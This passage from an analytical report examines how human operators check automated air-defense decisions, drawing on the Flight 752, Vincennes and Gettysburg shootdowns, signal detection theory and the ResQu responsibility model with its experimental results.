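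An almost conclusive source was available outside the vehicle. By Iran's own account, a military-run coordination center at the Tehran air traffic control facility had civil radar data and details of Flight 752, and the military had cleared the flight before it started its engines. Such clearance was the only measure Iran applied to protect departing flights from its own air defenses. It could protect Flight 752 only if someone passed the information on to the launcher, and the Government of Canada could not find out whether anyone did.

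According to Iran's report, the recordings at the operator's command center contain no trace of his reported attempt to call it. The Canadian team found no evidence that jamming had blocked the call, and considered it more plausible that either the network or the people at the other end were overloaded.

Under the procedure World of Aviation quotes from the July 2020 report, an operator who can't reach the center and receives no order to fire is not authorized to fire. The Canadian team thought Iran had probably delegated authority to fire further down the hierarchy than usual that night, but was very unlikely to have given it to a single operator. The team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator acted without approval. On these facts, he had full power to hold fire, and the procedure required him to.

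By the four-part test, the operator who shot down Flight 752 had no independent source he could reach, except perhaps the camera. He had little time, though more than Iranian commanders claimed. The Canadian team obtained unconfirmed information that he could have been a trainer on the Tor. If that is right, inexperience does not explain much about the shootdown.

The two governments also disagree about what the launcher did before 06:07. Iran claims that it was on standby for more than an hour, which would normally mean its radar was off. In that case the crew had a radar picture for only five minutes before Flight 752 took off, and had not seen an earlier departure that might have alerted them to the error. The Canadian team finds this hard to believe, because the unit was on the highest alert and expecting an attack. It also doubts that moving 100 meters would disturb the alignment, because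 a Tor would probably drive that distance under its own power, and such systems don't usually need realigning afterwards.

If the radar was on, four airliners on similar paths had already appeared to come from Iraq since 05:00. Under Iran's stated rules, the operator would have reported each one to his command, which should have noticed that the reported direction matched nothing in its own picture. The team concludes that command very likely missed numerous chances to find the error. It infers this from the level of alert and the written procedure, not from recordings, but the conclusion fits the circumstances better than Iran's version. It doesn't explain why the crew let four airliners pass and fired on the fifth. Command may have replied on the earlier occasions. If so, the link to command had worked as a check all night, and a single failure was enough to cause the disaster.

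Iran's final report attributes the failure of its safety measures to "an unanticipated error in threat identifications", as quoted by the Aviation Safety Network. The error seems to have been foreseeable. Iran's military had rated the danger of misidentification as very high for flights crossing the Iraqi border but low for those leaving Tehran, although it had just placed launchers on alert beside their flight path. If the airport had been closed for the night, the operator would not have had to tell airliners from missiles.

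### Flight 17 and two more recent cases

On July 17, 2014, a Buk missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. Dutch-led investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade and the launch to farmland controlled by pro-Russian separatists. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in obtaining and using the weapon. The investigators suspended their work the following year without having identified the launcher's crew, so there is no public account of what the crew had on its screen, whether it tried to contact anyone, or how long it took to decide.

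The equipment suggests that the crew was isolated. A Buk launcher has its own radar and can fire alone, but a complete battery also includes a longer-range search radar and a command vehicle, and neither appears in photographs and videos of the launcher's journey. The airliner was at 33,000 feet, just above the airspace that Ukraine had closed, with a transponder that identified it to any civil controller. At a typical cruising speed of 250 meters per second, it would have covered 30 kilometers in two minutes, so time may not have been the main obstacle. If the crew mistook it for a military transport, as some experts believe, the missing element was probably an independent source. Nobody can assess the other three elements without knowing more about the crew.

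The evidence on Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 is also incomplete. On December 25, 2024, the aircraft was damaged while approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. It crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Kazakhstan's preliminary report described damage from objects that struck the aircraft from outside. In October 2025 President Putin acknowledged that two Russian air defense missiles, fired at a drone, had exploded a few meters away. Press reports name the type of launcher and describe orders to its crew, but no official inquiry has published what the operators saw. Even less is established about a light aircraft reported shot down near Kolomna, southeast of Moscow, in March 2026. Such a mistake is plausible, since Ukraine has converted light aircraft into attack drones and even a clear camera image might not distinguish one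 from a private flight, but it would take an investigation to establish what happened. In both cases, it remains unknown what the operators' check lacked.

### Launchers outside the wider air picture

The crew in Kuwait lacked a working direct link because it was waiting for a shipment, and the crew in Tehran probably lacked one because the network was overloaded. Neither inquiry found that an enemy had cut the link. An army that prepares its crews only for jamming may therefore overlook the more common ways a launcher becomes isolated, especially in the first days of a war, when units are moving and everyone is trying to use the same channels.

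Armies have good reason to build launchers that can fight alone, because an attacker will try to destroy radars and command posts first, and a launcher that needs their permission to fire goes out of action with them. Canada's experts noted that launchers such as the Tor are also among the first targets, which puts their crews under intense psychological pressure. The ability to fire alone is most useful when communication links are down, but that is also when the crew has the least evidence about what it is firing at.

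When a data link fails, an aircraft's absence from the link's list of friends is no longer evidence that it is hostile, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a working link lists 95 percent of friendly aircraft and never lists a hostile one. A hostile aircraft is then 20 times as likely to be absent from the list as a friendly one. When the link is down, every aircraft is absent, so absence doesn't help distinguish the two. A crew usually knows when it has lost contact, which gives it an advantage over an operator with a dead IFF set, because it can discount the absence if it has learned to.

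The American rules let an isolated battery fire in self-defense, while the Iranian procedure required an isolated operator to hold fire. Holding fire is safer for airliners, but it lets an enemy disarm a launcher just by jamming its radio. One compromise would be to make an isolated crew hold fire against aircraft but let it fire at missiles, which leave less time to decide and are more certain to be hostile.

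The compromise would not have saved any of the three aircraft whose shootdowns are best documented. The Patriot crew in Kuwait thought the Tornado was an anti-radiation missile, the system treated the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the Tor operator took Flight 752 for a cruise missile. An exception for missiles removes the protection from any aircraft that the computer or the operator has mistaken for one.

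## When contrary evidence is at hand and goes unused: USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

The crews of two U.S. Navy cruisers were much better informed than the isolated launcher crews in Kuwait and Tehran. The *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing 290 people, and the *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter in December 2024. Both ships had the Aegis system, a large team in the combat information center, and contact with other ships. In both cases, the captain fired despite evidence that the target was not an attacker.

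### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The fullest account of the *Vincennes* incident is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded radar measurements and the buttons most of the operators pressed, so its times and altitudes are more reliable than those in later retellings. The ship taped its radio circuits but apparently not its internal ones, so the report's account of what the crew said to each other comes mostly from memory.

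American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. Headquarters had warned them about a possible Iranian attack over the July 4 weekend, and Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. On the morning of July 3, Iranian gunboats fired on the *Vincennes*' helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate opened fire on the boats at 06:43 UTC and were still fighting them when Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late.

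| Time (UTC) | Recorded height and distance of the airliner | What happened aboard the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 900 feet at 47 nautical miles | The crew detects it and labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 2,500 feet at 44 | An operator checks the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | 4,000 feet at 40 | The crew sends the first warning, on a military frequency |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 | An operator reports a military IFF code and an F-14 |
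| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the fighter turns away |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 | The captain decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12,400 feet at just under 12 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet at 8 | The first of two missiles hits |

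The crew had the airliner on radar for six and a half to seven minutes before the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, depending on which of the investigation's figures is used. Bode and Watts give four minutes, which is closer to the time Rogers had after first hearing of a possible threat. Fogarty put that at about 3 minutes 40 seconds. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings as head of U.S. Central Command, thought Rogers had less than a minute to decide, because he did not have to choose until the aircraft came within about ten miles.

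Rogers spent much of that time focused on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. He kept his own display on them and relied on an air warfare adviser sitting beside him. At 06:50 one of the ship's two main guns jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the crew turned the ship sharply at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center.

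### How an airliner became an F-14

The crew labeled the aircraft "assumed enemy" because a standing order required American ships to give that label to every track that originated in Iran. They had no reason specific to this aircraft. The label would stay unless somebody showed that the aircraft was harmless. Crist had the order corrected afterwards.

The F-14 report came from an operator who selected and queried the aircraft on a separate IFF display as it left Bandar Abbas. The display accepted replies only from a certain distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. He left the setting over the airport for almost 90 seconds. The weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query. The operator saw a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and he attributed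 it to the airliner.

Fogarty's team could not establish which aircraft sent the code, but it was not Flight 655. Throughout the flight, the ship's main computer recorded only a civil code, 6760, from the airliner. After the F-14 report, another crew member, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and got only a civil reply. By then, people all over the room had heard "F-14", and somebody had labeled the track "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain.

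Aegis displayed a civil code and a steady climb, both of which fit an airliner, but the crew had to identify the aircraft themselves. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis was "never advertised" as able to identify an aircraft's type. The radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. Some retellings wrongly claim that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. The crew's mistake was not algorithm aversion, because Aegis had produced no identification for them to reject.

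The track's number also changed. The *Vincennes* first labeled it 4474, while the frigate *Sides* reported the same aircraft as 4131. The cruiser's computer correctly matched the two and kept 4131. Three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the *Vincennes* called up that track for five seconds, so somebody may have read the wrong aircraft's data under the old number.

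The investigators concluded that the data link had not confused the tracks, because the two aircraft never had the same number at the same time. A person could still have confused them. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at about 450 knots, but it was flying at about 380, while the aircraft then numbered 4474 was flying at 448. However, they also remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet shortly before the launch, when the tapes show it at 11,000 feet or more, so their memories are too unreliable to support the theory that someone mixed up the two aircraft.

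### The descent that never happened

According to the investigation, the captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, then began to report that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. He told the investigators he had used "every open spot" on the internal circuit to make sure the officers did not forget the aircraft while they fought the boats.

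One of the two explanations in the U.S. Department of Defense report is that he mixed up distance and altitude, or gave only the distance and his listeners took it for altitude. This is plausible because the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles away, so a countdown of "twelve, eleven, ten" could refer to miles or to thousands of feet. Crist wrote that the reports had the aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate this confusion would produce.

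The other explanation comes from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, whom Fogarty consulted because the crew's recollections differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator believed he was watching an F-14 that was ignoring warnings and heading for his ship. An attacking fighter would probably descend, so he perceived a descent.

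The specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and nobody can test their diagnosis on a single event. It is consistent with the studies that Liebhaber and Feher summarized, in which Navy personnel tended to fit conflicting data into the hypothesis they already had. The two explanations are also compatible, because a mix-up between miles and feet could have started the false report and the crew's expectation could explain why it persisted.

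The mistaken altitude report went uncorrected because nobody compared it with the altitude on a screen. Three other crew members supported it, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached the conclusion independently. At least one of them had a console that did not show altitude, so he could only have been repeating what he heard. The air warfare adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report to the captain without looking. He later explained that he "had no reason to doubt them".

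Rogers had given him that role because he was the ship's best air defense officer. The move left the adviser's usual position to a much less experienced officer, who worked mostly as a console operator. According to Crist, this removed a double check on reports from the people who tracked aircraft. The adviser also had to describe both the air and the surface battle to headquarters by radio, which left him less time to assess the aircraft himself.

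The reviewers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crowe thought the first report of it came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire and probably didn't determine that decision. Crist wrote that the adviser had described a rapid descent during the final 100 seconds and that his last report may have been pivotal. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's computer had been his only source of information. Rogers testified that altitude was one of many factors, so his account doesn't resolve the disagreement.

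### Reading each cue as a threat

Rogers and his adviser later listed more than a dozen reasons for thinking the aircraft was hostile. Several would have applied equally to an airliner.

| Evidence | How the crew read it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No answer to the warnings | Hostile intent | An airliner's crew busy with takeoff |
| No radar emissions | A fighter with its radar off | An airliner whose radar the ship could not detect |
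| Three or four miles from the center of the air corridor | Unlike an airliner | A corridor 20 miles wide |
| Late for any scheduled flight | Not an airliner | A delayed departure |
| Heading straight toward the ship | An attack run | The route to Dubai |

The speed also proved little, because the Airbus was flying at about 380 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400. Another item on the list probably had no basis. The adviser recalled that the aircraft seemed to turn toward the nearby frigate after Rogers ordered the crew to lock a fire-control radar onto it. But the tapes show that one officer had not completed the authorization, so a colleague pressed the request button more than 20 times without success. The system assigned a radar only after Rogers had turned the firing key. The adviser may therefore have believed the aircraft was reacting to a radar lock that had not happened.

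The crew sent some of its warnings on a military frequency that an airliner can't receive. Fogarty thought the Iranian pilots were probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor the civil distress frequency, but Crowe called their failure to monitor it and respond negligent. The warnings on that frequency also didn't make clear which aircraft the ship meant. A month earlier, a British Airways crew had heard such a warning from another American ship, turned as instructed, and nearly collided with a second airliner.

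The crew did consider other possibilities and act on some contrary evidence. At 06:51 an officer told Captain Rogers and his adviser that the aircraft was "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial air traffic, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment. A minute later, with the aircraft at 20 miles, the adviser wanted to shoot, but Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no emissions from a fighter's radar. Still, the doubt led nobody to verify the code or the altitude, and Rogers later judged the lack of emissions compatible with an F-14.

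Crowe argued that correcting the crew's mistakes might not have saved the airliner, because a military pilot could send a civil code and fly along an air corridor as camouflage. Headquarters had also warned that a suicide attacker was likely to look normal until the last moment. If a commander believes this, evidence of normal behavior loses much of its value.

A made-up example shows how much. Suppose 95 percent of airliners look like airliners to the crew, while only 5 percent of attackers do. If the crew starts at even odds, seeing normal behavior lowers the probability of an attack to 5 percent. Now suppose half of all attackers deliberately imitate airliners, and 95 percent of those succeed. Half of all attackers then look normal, and the same observation leaves a probability of

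*0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95) = 34 percent*

That is above the earlier firing threshold of 17 percent, which assumed that a missed attack is five times as harmful as a wrongful shot. The crew would therefore fire on an aircraft even after correctly observing that it was behaving like an airliner. But if the crew initially puts the chance of an attack at 5 percent, normal behavior lowers it to under 3 percent, even with so many imitators, and the crew should hold fire.

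Crowe's defense therefore depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. The recent warnings and the gun battle made one more likely, but air traffic controllers in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July, and Iran had rarely used fighters against shipping since 1986. Rogers did not have to quantify that likelihood. His crew had begun by assuming the aircraft was hostile, and Crowe wrote that the captain had every right to suspect it until somebody proved otherwise.

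### The frigate with the same track

The frigate *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and had followed the aircraft since 06:48. Around 06:51, one of its crew queried the airliner, read a civil code and an altitude of 7,000 feet, and concluded that it was a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for this regular Iranian service. He and a colleague remembered telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The identification came about three minutes before the launch, though some accounts place it at the moment of firing. By 06:53, people in the frigate's combat information center were shouting about a commercial aircraft.

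The captain of the *Sides* judged the aircraft no threat. The U.S. Department of Defense report gives a more limited picture of his judgment than later accounts, which often present him as having read the same data correctly. He noted that the aircraft would pass his ship at a distance, that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, that nobody had detected a fighter's radar, and that earlier flights had been harmless. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. These were good reasons for the *Sides* not to fire, but the first did not apply to the *Vincennes*, because the aircraft was heading toward it.

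He had also reached his conclusion without identifying the aircraft as an airliner, and his ship was not in a gunfight, so the comparison can't show that he was simply a better judge than Rogers. It does show that a crew could find the contrary evidence in the time available.

That evidence did not reach the *Vincennes*. The timeline contains no message from the *Sides* disputing the F-14 label, although the cruiser had taken command of the frigate minutes earlier and the two ships shared a data link. The link transmitted positions and altitudes automatically, but someone on the frigate had to report by voice the conclusion that the aircraft was probably an airliner, and that conclusion apparently never left the frigate's combat information center.

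### The Gettysburg and the jets coming home

The cruiser *Gettysburg* coordinated the air defense of the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of December 21, 2024, jets from the carrier attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis replied with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. The carrier's air wing reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain told investigators that the reassignment surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

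His crew had little recent practice with the carrier. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group. It rejoined three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning the strike. Citing the command investigation, Seck reports that the air defense briefing for that night did not reach every unit. The Navy published the investigation in December 2025 with many conclusions blacked out.

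A friendly jet answers IFF queries and broadcasts its position and identity over Link 16, the military data network. Both systems were unreliable on the *Gettysburg*. The IFF display sometimes showed old information, failed to show encrypted replies, or did not connect a reply with the right track. Link 16 had performed badly for weeks and failed completely for about three hours that evening, returning a little more than two hours before the shootdown. These faults were separate, but their effect was similar to that of a common-cause failure because a friendly jet could be missing from both systems.

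The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system wasn't working, so they had no reason to discount a missing reply. According to TWZ, nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. Others aboard knew that IFF was unreliable, since several watchstanders later described its failures in detail.

The radar picture was also incomplete. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage while the ship's helicopter was landing and didn't restore it until shortly before the engagements. An American radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar too, so the operators may have had only a short history of the returning jets' movements. They also mistakenly believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed on the carrier, which would have left no innocent explanation for an unknown track heading toward the ships, and they had good reason to expect cruise missiles.

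At 23:25 UTC, the *Gettysburg* fired at an F/A-18 that its crew had mistaken for an anti-ship missile. The jet, fitted as a tanker, was approaching the carrier to land. The jet's two aviators saw the launch and at first assumed the target was a drone. When the missile turned toward them, they ejected, and both survived. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18, which had recently refueled from the first. Its pilot switched on the afterburners and considered ejecting, but waited when he saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him.

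Evidence of the mistake appeared almost at once. The carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a cruise missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The published times are too imprecise to show whether this happened before the second launch. For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the officer supervising the watch gave no order to cease fire or break off an attack. TWZ reports that crew members ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

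Those five minutes began when the ship reported that it was engaging a target, and throughout them the watch officer failed to act on signs of a mistake. The captain's decision time before the first launch is a separate period, and its length is less clear.

The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third American jet but didn't fire. The published findings don't explain why, so this may not have been a successful check. Somebody may have recognized the aircraft, heard the warning or not finished preparing the shot.

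It is also hard to reconstruct what the captain could have known. The investigators judged that the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify firing, but press accounts of their report don't list which items pointed to friendly jets. One possible clue was that the jets were approaching the carrier, although an anti-ship missile would do the same. The investigators concluded that the captain had lost situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. According to Task & Purpose, they also said that physiological and psychological factors may have reduced the watch team's ability to understand what was happening. This explanation resembles the one for the *Vincennes* but is less specific, and no minute-by-minute record comparable to the 1988 one is public.

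### Whether more time would have helped

The *Vincennes* is an unusually direct test of whether extra time helps, because Rogers gave himself more of it. He had permission to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft responded, but he waited until it was just under 12 miles away. At the aircraft's recorded speed, this added about 80 seconds. In that time, the airliner kept transmitting the same civil code and climbed another 2,000 feet, but the information Rogers received got worse because the false reports of a descent began.

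Reading the altitude on the adviser's console would have taken a second or two, so another minute would have helped only if somebody had used it to look. The crew might well have checked it if there had been no gunboats, since Rogers and his adviser were both dividing their attention between two battles. They lacked attention more than time, although the two are hard to separate when a captain has to decide within a minute.

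A much longer wait could have provided better evidence. The carrier *Forrestal* launched an F-14 at 06:47, and its pilot could have seen that the aircraft was an Airbus if he had got close enough. But Rogers could not wait for that without letting the aircraft come overhead. An Iranian Maverick missile had a range of up to 13 miles, and his own defensive missiles became less effective inside 10 miles.

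A one-sentence warning that IFF was unreliable would probably have helped the *Gettysburg*'s operators on duty more than another minute at the display. There had been weeks in which to give every watch that warning. A few more seconds might have allowed someone to call the jets or ask the carrier whether all its aircraft had landed, but an operator who trusts IFF and believes no friendly aircraft are in the air has no obvious reason to do either.

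Extra time is therefore most useful to a crew that already has a doubt and a specific way to resolve it. On the *Vincennes*, an officer raised the right doubt three minutes before the launch, but nobody was responsible for pursuing it. On the *Gettysburg*, the false belief that the equipment worked may have kept the doubt from arising.

### The crew or the machine

On the *Vincennes*, the crew was less reliable than the equipment. The radar measured the aircraft's climb correctly, the main computer recorded the right code, and investigators found no fault in Aegis that contributed to the shootdown. But the displays were awkward to work with. The IFF display could show a reply from the wrong place, and the captain's large screens did not show altitude. Fogarty and Crowe both recommended changing those screens, and display research after 1988 took up the wider problem of display design.

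Aegis had better data than the captain's advisers gave him, but it could not determine whether the aircraft was an airliner, so the case does not show that the machine should have made the decision. If Aegis had been programmed to attack any assumed enemy that came close and ignored warnings, it would have attacked Flight 655 too, despite using the correct altitude, because it would have followed the crew's standing assumption about aircraft from Iran.

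The *Gettysburg*'s equipment was much weaker. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" but affected the surface fleet generally, and TWZ reports that the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. A working IFF system would have identified the jets, but the people aboard had known for weeks that theirs was failing. The Navy blamed poor integration with the carrier group and, in words quoted by Janes, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain's view of the situation strongly enough.

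The Navy reached opposite verdicts on the two captains. In 1988, Fogarty's investigation found that Rogers had acted prudently and attributed no culpable conduct to anyone aboard. The Secretary of Defense ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Crist had reported. The *Gettysburg*'s captain lost his command in January 2025, and the investigation later called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

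The investigations also used different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he had received and used, which included a fighter's code and a reported descent that never took place. The later investigators judged the *Gettysburg*'s captain by "the totality of information available" to him. Rogers's decision would be harder to defend under that standard, because the correct altitude was on a console beside him. Fogarty's 1988 standard is fairer to a captain whose team misinforms him during a gunfight, but it gives the team little reason to make sure he hears the evidence against firing.

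## How to measure whether the operator's check changes the outcome

The inquiries into the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* each reconstructed one decision after it had gone wrong, so they can't show whether a crew's checks usually help. Showing that requires comparing what happened to many tracks with what the system would have done to them without the crew. The number of launches that operators approved or vetoed is the easiest record to collect, but it is very weak evidence of whether their checks help.

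Suppose a system labels 1,000 tracks hostile, but 50 of them are friendly. An operator vetoes one launch in ten at random. On average, this stops 5 of the 50 mistaken shots and lets through 95 of the 950 real attackers. Of the 900 tracks still fired on, 45 are friendly, the same 5 percent as without the vetoes. The operator has changed 100 outcomes without adding any information about which tracks were hostile.

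### Skill and caution

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity and threshold, which a veto count combines. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a person or machine can tell two kinds of object apart. The threshold is how much evidence they require before they act.

The operator's impression of how threatening each track is can be treated as a number. Friendly aircraft produce numbers scattered around a low average, and hostile aircraft produce numbers scattered around a higher one. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. At 0 the operator can't distinguish the two groups, and at 3 their numbers barely overlap. The threshold is the number above which the operator fires. Raising it spares more friendly aircraft and lets more hostile aircraft through, but doesn't change sensitivity.

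Two rates are enough to calculate sensitivity:

*d′ = z(share of hostile tracks engaged) − z(share of friendly tracks engaged)*

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The random operator engages 90 percent of both groups, so *d′* is 0. Suppose a second operator also vetoes 100 launches, but 40 of those launches were mistakes by the system. This operator engages 93.7 percent of the hostile tracks and 20 percent of the friendly ones, so *d′* is 1.53 + 0.84 = 2.37.

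The second operator is skilled but may still do more harm than good. If a missed attack is five times as harmful as a wrongful shot, as in the earlier example, the vetoes prevent 40 units of harm and cause 300. Because the system's "hostile" label is right 19 times for every time it is wrong, the operator should veto only when the evidence is at least about 95 times (19 × 5) more likely to come from a friend than from an attacker. If an equally skilled operator used roughly that threshold, the results would be very different.

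| Operator | Vetoes | Mistaken shots stopped | Attackers let through | Net harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoes at random | 100 | 5 | 95 | −470 |
| Skilled, but vetoes too readily | 100 | 40 | 60 | −260 |
| Equally skilled, vetoes only on strong evidence | About 13 | 12 | 1 | +7 |

The only operator who helps has a veto rate of about 1 percent, which an outsider could easily mistake for rubber-stamping. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, offers a better standard than the veto rate by considering how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, including the risks that human intervention adds.

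### The ResQu model

An operator's contribution also depends on how good the machine is. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate how much of a joint decision comes from the person. This share, which the paper calls causal responsibility, is separate from blame or legal liability.

In the main example, a weapon classifies each object as a target or as "noise", meaning something that resembles a target but should not be attacked. The operator then decides whether to engage the object. The calculation has four inputs: how common targets are, the machine's sensitivity, the operator's sensitivity, and the relative severity of the two kinds of error, which determines the thresholds.

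The model also assumes that the operator and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties of the object, such as its appearance and its radar signature. Triangulation requires this independence. If the operator can only reread the radar track, the model would overstate how much the operator could contribute.

The measure itself comes from information theory. Entropy, written *H*, is the uncertainty about a result, in bits. For a yes-or-no decision where "yes" has probability *p*,

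*H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. If *X* is the operator's decision and *Y* is the machine's label, the human share of the outcome is

*share = H(X given Y) / H(X)*

The denominator is how uncertain the operator's decision is to someone who hasn't seen the label, and the numerator is how uncertain it remains once they have. The fraction is 0 if the operator always follows the label, because seeing the label then removes all the uncertainty, and 1 if the decisions are unrelated to the label.

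Douer and Meyer calculated the share for an ideally rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the share falls below 20 percent, and beyond three times it is close to zero. When the operator is more than three times as sensitive as the machine, the share is close to 100 percent. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 percent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor, because a poor machine's label is of little use to the operator.

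The share also rises when the operator and the machine's designers weigh errors differently. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is under 10 percent if their thresholds match, and 40 to 50 percent if the thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. A rational operator then relies less on the machine, even though it is much better at telling the objects apart, because its threshold reflects a different weighing of errors.

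### One calculation from start to finish

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with what people did. Participants acted as factory inspectors, and 40 percent of the items they inspected were defective. They gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. In the condition examined here, the person's sensitivity is 1 and the machine's is 2.3.

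Out of 1,000 items, 400 are defective. The machine flags 350 of these, along with 75 of the 600 good ones. A flagged item is defective 82 percent of the time, and an unflagged one about 9 percent. Given these odds and the points at stake, an ideal inspector overrules a flag only if the item looks at least seven times more likely to be good than defective. To reject an unflagged item, the inspector needs equally strong evidence that it is defective. An inspector with a sensitivity of 1 rarely sees evidence that strong.

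| | Inspector rejects | Inspector accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine flags the item | 417 | 8 |
| Machine passes the item | 8 | 567 |

The inspector rejects about 42 percent of all items, so the entropy of the decision is 0.983 bits. Once the machine's verdict is known, the inspector disagrees with it only about 2 percent of the time after a flag and 1 percent after a pass. The remaining uncertainty, averaged over both verdicts, is 0.116 bits:

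*share = 0.116 / 0.983 = 12 percent*

That 12 percent improves accuracy very little. On the same assumptions, the inspector corrects about 9 of the machine's 125 errors and introduces about 6 new ones.

### What people did in the experiments

In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University judged whether items were good or defective from the length of a rectangle, while a red or green square showed the machine's classification. Douer and Meyer controlled each person's sensitivity by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Half the participants had a sensitivity of 1 and half had 2.3, and each worked with one machine at each level. They made 100 decisions with each machine, and the researchers analyzed the last 50, after the participants had learned the task.

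A second experiment gave 30 other students a sensitivity of 1 and two machines, each with a sensitivity of 2.3. One machine's threshold matched the students' incentives. The other flagged almost every defective item but also 65 percent of the good ones.

The researchers calculated the measured share from the participants' decisions. They also asked participants how much they felt they had contributed, and averaged three answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

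| Person's *d′* | Machine's *d′* | Share in theory | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3, matching threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3, different threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model predicted the order of the results well. The correlation between predicted and measured results across the six conditions was 0.98, although six averages are few. The large exception, in both experiments, was that people with poor sensitivity and a good machine overruled it far more often than they should have, which nearly quadrupled their share of the outcome. Together, person and machine had an effective sensitivity of 2.0, lower than the machine's own 2.3. With an even threshold, that means about 159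 errors per 1,000 items, compared with 125 for the machine alone.

How much people felt they had contributed correlated closely with their measured contribution (0.94). But a further analysis found that this feeling depended mostly on how good they thought the machine was, and less on what they had actually contributed. An operator's impression of having made a difference is therefore weak evidence that they did. *Don't blame me* (2026), a related study of people overseeing a simulated system, reports that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

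The second experiment is relevant to Patriot, whose criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also broad enough to catch many harmless tracks. When a machine raises alarms too readily, its operator has more to decide. The students could base their decisions on the rectangle they saw, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had no equivalent information.

The participants were students doing a simple task with up to 30 seconds per item, and they learned after every answer whether it was right. An air defense operator may go months without seeing the system make an error, and may never learn the true identity of an aircraft that flew on. Without that feedback, operators will probably find it harder to judge when to overrule the system.

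### Influence and accuracy

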